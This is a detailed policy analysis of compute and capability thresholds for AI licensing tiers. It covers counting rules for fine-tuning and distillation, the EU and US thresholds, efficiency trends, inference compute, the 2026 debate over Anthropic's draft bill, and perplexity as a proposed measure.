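Under SB 53, the total for a model includes the original training run and any later modification the developer applies to it. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed the threshold if fine-tuning added another 1.2 × 10²⁵. A company that did both would clearly be covered. Coverage is less clear if a second company did the fine-tuning, because the law's definition of a developer refers to someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The second company could argue that it had used only the 1.2 × 10²⁵.

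The Commission looks instead at how much compute the second company added. As a guide, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version, with legal duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the original already counted as posing systemic risk, the new version does too.

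The Commission chose a share rather than a fixed number because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The Commission accepts that few modifications met this test in 2025, but expects more to meet it as companies spend more on them.

If the second company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission uses the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10²⁵, so the company becomes a provider if it adds more than a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For the 6 × 10²⁵ model, this is a sixth of the amount that would apply if the company knew the real figure. Original developers could prevent this problem for their customers by publishing their totals.

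The one-third test also leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is above the EU's threshold, but the first company never reached the threshold and the second added less than a third of the original compute. On this test alone, neither would have systemic-risk duties for the new version. If three companies in turn each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, the total would more than double without any of them exceeding a third. The Commission describes the test as indicative, so it has some room to decide such cases differently.

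*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* recommends counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, after finding a statistically significant performance improvement of about 2% when fine-tuning used at least 14.4% of that compute. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used fixed thresholds, treating a fine-tuned covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

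These rules are reasonable for deciding when a second company should take on duties, but they work less well for deciding whether a single developer's fine-tuning counts. Under the 15% rule, a developer could add 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to its own 9 × 10²⁵ model and leave them out of the total, because they amount to 13% of the original compute. The Commission's final guidelines avoid this by treating everything a provider does after the start of pre-training as part of the same model, so the model's total keeps growing.

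### Distillation, reuse and expansion

Distillation raises a similar question, though the student acquires the teacher's abilities without reusing its weights. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It then uses 10²⁴ to generate private training examples with the teacher and 4 × 10²⁴ to train a student on them. Under the Commission's rules, generating the examples counts toward the student's compute, but training the teacher does not. The student's total is 5 × 10²⁴, a fortieth of the teacher's and half of the EU's threshold.

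There are practical reasons for leaving out the teacher's compute. The student's developer may have used another company's model over the internet and not know how much compute went into training it. Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably work out how much of a teacher's training compute is reflected in the quality of its examples. Counting the full amount would also add the same 2 × 10²⁶ operations to every student's total, even if the student learned only one narrow skill.

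*Defending Compute Thresholds* estimates that distillation and related ways of reusing a model can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and recommends that regulators take this into account. Multiplying the student's total by ten would give 5 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold but under 10²⁶. However, ten is the top of the range, so applying it to every student would overstate the compute for most of them. It would be simpler to leave the count as it is and require the developer to declare which teacher it used, so that the regulator could decide whether to test the student.

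Model expansion means adding parameters to a trained model and then continuing to train it. *Defending Compute Thresholds* puts the compute saving over training a large model from scratch at 20–76%. If a company spends 3 × 10²⁵ operations on a small model and 4 × 10²⁵ after expanding it, the total is 7 × 10²⁵. Training an equivalent model from scratch would have taken about 8.8 × 10²⁵ operations if expansion saved 20%, and about 2.9 × 10²⁶ if it saved 76%. This range is so wide that adjusting totals for the saving would be a poor basis for a legal threshold. Regulators can at least require developers to count the small model's compute, as the Commission does with its rule that a total must include the compute used to train any weights the developer starts from.

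Developers can also merge several models into one. If ten models, each trained separately with 10²⁵ operations, become the experts in a single mixture-of-experts model, the Commission would count 10²⁶ operations in total. The Frontier Model Forum would do the same if the developer then trained the combined model, but it would not add together the compute of models that work side by side, such as a chatbot and a separate safety filter.

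Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, 10²⁵, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. Adding up all the compute is the safer default, as long as any training the models share is counted only once.

### Estimating before the run

A licence to train has to be based on a forecast of the run's compute. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before pre-training begins, and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know this between one and three weeks before the final pre-training run.

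The developer can first estimate compute from the planned number of parameters and tokens, then check the estimate against the chips it has reserved, using the utilisation it achieved in earlier runs. Hardware failures should not change the forecast much. During Llama 3's training, a chip failed about every three hours, but this lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%. The developer then has to add the compute it plans to use for synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This part of the forecast is likely to be less certain, because the developer may decide how much more training to do after seeing how the model performs. For this reason, the Commission asks developers who expect to stay below the threshold to keep monitoring their total compute throughout the model's life.

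The Commission accepts any estimate the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This is a reasonable allowance before a run, but it creates two problems near a threshold. The developer in the worked example might leave out its synthetic data and report 7.8 × 10²⁵. With a 30% margin, the true figure could be just over 10²⁶ even without the synthetic data. Read literally, the rule would also let a developer that expected to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ report 9.5 × 10²⁵, because the higher number is within 30% of the lower one.

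A licensing rule could prevent this by requiring the developer to report a single best estimate and a range. If the top of the range crossed the threshold, the developer would have to notify the regulator and separately list anything it had left out. This would cover some runs that are actually below the threshold, which is acceptable because the duty is light.

After training, the developer knows how many tokens it used and has records from its chips, so the margin should be much narrower. The 6% difference between the short and detailed calculations for Llama 3.1 suggests a 10% margin would be achievable for a conventional model. A regulator could then use the final count to confirm or change the tier, and check separately whether the declared figure is true.

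## Where to draw the compute lines

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, while California, New York and the federal FRONTIER Act all use 10²⁶. The EU's figure is lower mainly because it covered the leading models of its day, whereas 10²⁶ was meant for models that did not exist yet.

### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this as the first compute threshold in practice and puts it at about five times the compute of GPT-4. No known model had reached it. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but by then California's SB 1047 had used the same number, and later US laws and bills kept it.

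The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered existing models from the start. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler found one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, that was above the threshold according to its developer, and several others, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, that were above it according to outside estimates. The AI Act's underlying test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have them, but its provider can present evidence that it poses no systemic risk.

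A threshold above the frontier catches the few models most likely to have abilities nobody has seen, though it may miss some models that are already dangerous. A threshold at the frontier lets a government check what companies say about their current best models. A threshold below the frontier leaves a wide margin of safety but burdens many harmless developers. In 2024, Heim and Koessler judged the US threshold to be above the frontier and the EU threshold to be at it.

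Both thresholds have since fallen relative to the largest training runs, although neither number has changed. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) associates today's leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations. If that is right, the US threshold is now about a tenth of the compute used in the largest runs, and the EU's is about a hundredth.

Executive Order 14110 also had a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether such a threshold makes sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so many laboratories could cross it. Data quality also affects these tools more than the size of the training run does.

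### Thresholds in proposals for international agreements

Proposals for international agreements usually have a second, higher threshold above which nobody may train at all. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that four gave figures: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

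| Proposal | Training compute: regulated above | Training compute: banned above | Post-training | Processing speed (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10²⁵ | No figure | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² (monitoring) | 10²⁴ | Banned above 10²³ | Monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ (licence) | 10²⁷ | Licence for changes that add capability | Licence above 10¹⁷, ban above 10¹⁹ |
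| Aguirre | 10²⁵ (licence) | 10²⁷ | No figure | Licence above 10¹⁸, ban above 10²⁰ |

The compute limits in the proposed bans differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Miotti and colleagues would stop developers at about the size of today's largest runs, as would Aguirre. Scher and colleagues would stop them at a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. They also set a separate limit on post-training. Otherwise, a developer could keep improving an existing large model without another pre-training run.

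The limits on processing speed apply to data centres, so an inspector can check them by counting chips before any training starts. They also slow any attempt to reach a banned total of operations. At Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ operations per second, a data centre running at full speed would need 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, to reach the banned total of 10²⁷ operations. At Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10¹⁹, it would need more than three years, which would give inspectors many chances to notice. Sixteen H100s, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, would take a week to reach Scher and colleagues' monitoring threshold and about two years to reach their ban.

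Low thresholds are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellite images reliably reveal data centres equivalent to at least 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive cooling. At full speed, those 100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about four months, and 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ in the same time. A ban at 10²⁴ would therefore depend on tracking chips from the factory onwards, since inspectors could not count on finding hidden sites.

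### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler see a compute threshold as a first filter, so they prefer light duties that a regulator can later lift. Regulators would use the threshold to choose which models to examine more closely, then use the results to decide which safeguards those models need. Heim and Koessler compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then go into detail. They would also have the threshold trigger some precautions that must be in place before any test results exist, such as protecting the weights from theft.

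Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, published her objections in 2024 while leading the research lab of the AI company Cohere. She calls the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she also argues that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that much of what a model can do depends on how people use it after training.

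Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but overlooks what thresholds are for. Their reply works well against the complaint that compute is a crude measure. If a very large model is harmless, testing will show it, and the developer will have lost some time and money. The reply only partly answers the complaint that thresholds go out of date, because somebody has to keep updating them.

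Using a compute threshold as a first filter does not answer the objection that dangerous models may fall below it. Later review can correct false alarms above the threshold, but nobody reviews the models below it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and leave part of that problem to other laws. A licensing regime would need its own way of finding these models, such as capability tests that do not depend on compute.

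The filter argument is also weaker when crossing the threshold triggers heavy duties. Having to get permission to train is a heavy duty, and the regulator must decide before there is a model to test. The regulator could stay close to Heim and Koessler's idea by letting a run go ahead after a short notice period unless it finds a specific reason to stop the run.

### How many models each threshold catches

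A regulator needs to know roughly how many models it will have to examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute developers would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Epoch AI made a similar projection in June 2025, based on trends in investment and in how developers distribute compute among models.

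| Forecast | Threshold | By | Median number of models | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 30 | Not given |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | More than 200 | Not given |

The forecasts are reasonably consistent. In both, the number of new models above a fixed threshold rises every year, so a regulator that could handle the workload in 2026 might be overwhelmed by 2029. But the ranges are wide. At 10²⁶, the top of Kumar and Manning's range is more than three times the bottom.

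Actual counts are much lower so far. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶ in April 2025. In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking only three above 10²⁶, compared with the 30 projected by the end of that year.

The forecast may have been too high, but secrecy probably explains much of the gap. Epoch AI can only count models whose compute it can estimate from what companies publish. If leading models now take around 10²⁷ operations, several must have passed 10²⁶ without appearing in the count. The public count is best treated as a minimum, and a government that required notification would soon have a more accurate one.

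### How efficiency erodes a fixed threshold

Researchers keep finding better model designs and training methods, so the compute needed for a given ability falls over time. If it falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both the US and the EU thresholds.

The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives a figure of nine months. Small differences in the rate add up quickly:

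| Halving time | Fall per year | Compute after three years for an ability that now takes 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 7 × 10²³ |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 9 months | 2.5-fold | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

At the slow end of these estimates, the EU's threshold would still catch the ability after three years, but at the fast end it would be more than ten times too high to catch it. The estimates also predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Heim and Koessler cite research that estimated the gains from post-training techniques as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, and suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements.

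According to Heim and Koessler, the threshold should fall no faster than the compute needed to reach a given ability. That ability may become less dangerous as society learns to cope with it, for example because defenders use the same models to fix software flaws before criminals find them. Experience may also show that models above the threshold are safer than regulators feared, which would be a reason to raise it.

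Heim and Koessler report that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. On that trend, a run of 10²⁵ operations that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $2 million in 2028. Cheaper chips bring smaller companies and perhaps universities above the threshold, although they do not make a run of that size more dangerous. A regulator that also lowers the threshold to keep up with more efficient training has to supervise even more developers.

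Some researchers would instead measure "effective compute", the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a run of 6 × 10²⁵ using that method has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now. Experts have not agreed which measure of performance to use, developers can measure performance only after training, and outsiders would need confidential details to check the result.

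### Why inference compute escapes every threshold

Inference compute can make up for a smaller training run. A model can reason for longer, or make many attempts at a problem and have software pick the best. Ansari compared the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory approach, and found that none attaches any duty to inference. The US state laws likewise count operations used to train or modify a model. Inference counts only in special cases, such as generating training data under the European Commission's rules.

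The compute used to answer a question is negligible compared with training compute. The model in the worked count has 400 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train. It uses about two operations per parameter to produce a token, or 8 × 10¹¹, so a 1,000-token answer takes 8 × 10¹⁴. Making 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, with a million tokens of reasoning each, takes 8 × 10²⁰ operations. That is a million times as much as the short answer, but only 1/60,000 of the pre-training compute.

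Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers directly might take only 10²⁴ when the model can use more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative and will not hold for every task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it well, because each technique eventually stops helping and researchers then have to find a better one. But it also includes a chart from the ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, showing that performance kept improving as inference compute increased 10,000-fold.

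Simply adding inference to the total would not work. One customer might use a thousand tokens and another a billion with the same weights, so the model would have no single figure, and the developer would not know either amount when applying for permission to train. The sum across all customers would be a single figure, but it would mostly measure the model's popularity. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that this sum can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

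*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that a law could keep the 10²⁶ threshold for pre-training and add a lower one for some other systems. The lower threshold could apply, for example, to models trained to reason at length. Whether a model qualifies can be decided before release and does not depend on how each customer uses it. But the lower threshold would cover most new models from leading developers, so in practice it might amount to lowering the threshold for everyone.

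### Fixed, scheduled and relative thresholds

Every compute threshold now in force is a fixed number, although officials may have the power to change it. A legislature could instead pass a law that lowers the threshold by a set factor each year. It could also define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Heim and Koessler mention the largest run itself, or a tenth of it, as possible reference points. In its own statistics, Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute at release.

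These choices lead to very different results. Suppose all three thresholds start at 10²⁶ and the largest run today uses 10²⁷. Suppose also that the size of the largest run grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler found for past runs, and that efficiency improves threefold a year. The last column shows how much compute a developer would need today to match the best model that would fall below the threshold in three years.

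| Type of threshold | Value after three years | Compute needed today to match the best exempt model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Scheduled to fall threefold a year | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| A tenth of the largest run | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |

The scheduled threshold is the only one that keeps covering the same abilities, and only if the legislature guessed the rate correctly. It would also cover the most models. The relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 models would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run each year from 2025 to 2028. But this threshold would exempt models far more capable than any in use today. That is a problem if the danger comes from a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because the ability is just as dangerous after another company trains a larger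 model.

A relative threshold has practical problems too. A company cannot determine its tier if a competitor keeps the largest run secret, and one very large run could suddenly release every smaller developer from its duties. The regulator could address both problems by publishing the threshold as a number once a year and limiting how much it can rise.

The AI Act has elements of both approaches. Heim and Koessler take its definition of high-impact capabilities to refer to whichever models are most advanced at the time, and conclude that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold should be updated as those models change. On that reading, the threshold is already well below where it should be.

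A regime with several tiers can use a different type of threshold for each. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes a 2024 proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have required registration and benchmark tests for lower-compute models, and a safety plan and a permit for higher-compute ones. The lower threshold could be fixed or fall on a schedule, because registration is cheap and it is important not to miss any models. The upper threshold could be set relative to the largest training run, so that only a manageable number of models get the slowest and most expensive reviews. Capability tests would then have to catch any dangerous model between the two thresholds.

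### Stopping just below a threshold

A sharp threshold gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. A company planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations can avoid the US threshold by cutting the run by about a sixth. Using less compute generally makes a model less capable, as Heim and Koessler point out, but a cut this small would make little difference. The largest runs are growing fourfold a year, so the cut is equivalent to being about seven weeks behind.

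A mid-sized company whose planned training runs fall near the threshold would be most tempted to stay just below it. A leading developer could not stay there for long without falling behind. If its competitors' runs kept growing fourfold each year, it would be using a quarter of their training compute after one year and a sixteenth after two. It might, however, stop training early and make up some of the difference by using more compute at inference.

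There is little evidence either way on whether developers do this. Kumar and Manning note that their forecasts will be too high if legal requirements discourage companies from releasing models that would be covered. About 30 models were above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in April 2025, so many developers were willing to cross it, but the duties attached to it did not apply until August of that year. The three models that Epoch AI tracked above 10²⁶ all came out in 2025, after the US order was revoked and before SB 53 took effect, so their developers had no US threshold to avoid at release.

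If developers were avoiding a threshold, training runs would cluster just below it, with a gap just above. Outside estimates are too rough to reveal this pattern because they rely on guesses about data centre utilisation, which can change the result by a factor of two or three. The regulator would also miss it if only developers above the threshold had to report. It could detect the pattern with little extra work by asking developers for a one-page declaration once their runs reach half the threshold. The declarations would also show which companies were likely to cross the threshold next.

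### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

These questions came up in a public argument in October 2026 over the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. 24/7 Wall St. quotes him as saying that the bill as drafted would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes, he argued that compliance costs would fall hardest on small developers and help large ones compete against them.

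Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to criticism of the draft in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft put the company's published policy framework into legislative language because federal policymakers wanted to see what it might look like as a bill. Much of the statement dealt with other provisions, including the bill's effect on state laws and the evidence the government would need before a court blocked a model.

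There is still a reasonable case for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Large developers that sell in Europe already have to measure their compute against it. It also allows for efficiency gains. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁵ operations in late 2026 would achieve about as much as one of 2.7 × 10²⁶ in late 2023, when Executive Order 14110 set the US threshold at 10²⁶. By that measure, a 10²⁵ threshold in late 2026 would be less strict than the original order was.

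Sacks is right that the threshold would cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, and many start-ups could afford a cost of about $2 million in 2028. His phrase "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to support. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models worldwide will be above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, about twice as many as above 10²⁶, and some companies will have trained several of them.

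Advocates of stricter regulation criticized the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold is ten times higher, but Hashim considers it the stronger bill because of what it would do to the companies it covers. Congress could meet part of Sacks's objection without raising the draft's threshold by asking developers between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ only to register and report their test results.

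## Assigning tiers by what a model can do

Compute thresholds may already be missing some of the best models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed this on 4 December. The estimate of 10²⁷ operations for today's leading models is therefore probably too high, at least for Anthropic's. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models, however capable they are.

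A regulator could instead assign tiers by what a model can do, using a general measure of ability, a test of one dangerous skill, or a comparison with the best existing models.

### General measures and tests of one skill

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and each one covers a fairly narrow range of difficulty. Epoch AI combines many of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A summary by hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that the index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its simplest form, the method assumes:

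expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and a model with ability one unit higher should score 73%. The method can estimate ability from any subset of the benchmarks, so every model doesn't have to be tested on all of them. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks.

Suppose a tier began at 155 on Epoch AI's capability scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a regulator could not be sure whether it belonged in the tier. The best score has also risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so a tier with a fixed threshold would soon cover many more models.

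A model trained mainly on virology papers might have a modest score on a general index and still help someone make a weapon. Testers can check for this kind of danger with a test built around one kind of harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes a threat simulation in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps from a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the groups' success rates shows how much the model helps. If 20 of 50 people succeed with the model and 10 of 50 succeed without it, the difference is 20 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 38 points, so the model might be helping very little or a great deal.

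Hacking skills are cheaper to test because software can mark the result. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A trigger at 50% would have put the two models in different tiers. Whoever sets the trigger would still have to judge whether 50% on practice systems corresponds to a serious threat to a real bank or hospital.

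### The EU's comparison with the best models

The EU AI Act's test of "high-impact capabilities" compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the 10²⁵ presumption is a shortcut to that test. The European Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission has to consider. Several of the items concern the model's size or its number of users, and two concern capability:

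- The results of benchmarks and other evaluations. These include how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it can learn new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use.
- The kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each kind.

Annex XIII contains no scores or weights and names no benchmark. This lets the Commission act on unforeseen dangers, but a developer cannot work out its own tier from the list. The annex is therefore better suited to exceptional cases than to routine tier assignment.

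A comparison with the frontier, like a relative compute threshold, can exempt a model that is still dangerous. It also requires the regulator to know where the frontier is. If developers keep their strongest models in-house, a regulator that compares only released models will set the standard too low.

### Levels that developers set for themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have sorted their own models by capability since 2023. The if-then commitments in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) require the company to have matching safeguards in place if a model passes a capability threshold, such as a level of biological skill relevant to making weapons. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research into two levels,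 one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic admitted when explaining the change that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

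OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open up unprecedented ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* analyzes the change and describes what follows when a model reaches High.

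| Field | Safeguards required at OpenAI's High level |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls; protection against misuse if outsiders can use the model |
| Cybersecurity | The same, and probably protection against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

The framework did not yet specify what would follow if a model reached Critical. OpenAI has since tested a newer model and announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

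A legislature could not adopt these levels unchanged, though they resemble licensing tiers. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement compares a model's impact with that of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable assistant. That comparison depends on how OpenAI's staff work, so another company could apply the same definition to the same model and reach a different result. The framework also omits the details of the tests. And OpenAI can revise it at will, which under a law would amount to letting a developer repeal its own duties. In 2025, for example, OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside the framework.

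OpenAI's cybersecurity announcement also raises the problem of what standard of proof to use. Companies may be unable to confirm or rule out this ability in a large group of models. A company that moves a model up only when the danger is certain will put these models a level lower than a company that moves them up when in doubt. Legal tiers therefore need one standard for everybody.

They also need shared tests, and few exist. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law line by line. She found no agreed methods for evaluating weapons-related and hacking capabilities, loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, work with AI developers to create these methods. Khan objects that the companies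 would be helping to design the tests for their own models. She thinks the government could acquire the model access and expertise it lacks and do the evaluations itself.

The companies' descriptions of danger are still a useful starting point. A regulator could take what they have in common, such as serious help to a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon, and set a test and a pass mark for it that apply to every developer.

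### The proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure that developers already record during training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one in ten, its loss is 2.3 and its perplexity is 10. If the probability is always one in five, the loss is 1.6 and the perplexity is 5.

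In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He published the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, although this let competitors see where OpenAI stood. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

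Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea in the company's 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, with proof of sufficient safeguards before each step up. In a licensing system, each limit would be the threshold of a new tier. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, dismissed the call for evolving limits as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

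Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects gains in training efficiency. A staff member of the evaluation group METR made this point in a personal comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A developer can also measure perplexity as soon as pre-training ends, before it has a product to test.

Such a measure can move quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR, using OpenAI's data, that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.1 below the best model would last more than four years at the earlier rate but only about eight months at the later one. The change may be partly an artefact, since OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

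*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself named: scores are hard to compare between companies, they are detached from practical tests, they ignore progress outside pre-training, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Scores are hard to compare because companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Larsen and his co-authors think a third party could fairly easily produce a shared dataset.

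### Anthropic's figures and objections

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve. He welcomed shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but he raised three objections to using it as a limit.

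The most important is that loss does not register reinforcement learning. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses against the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Faisal reports the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

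A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet similarly scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Mowshowitz noticed something similar in OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite being almost three years apart.

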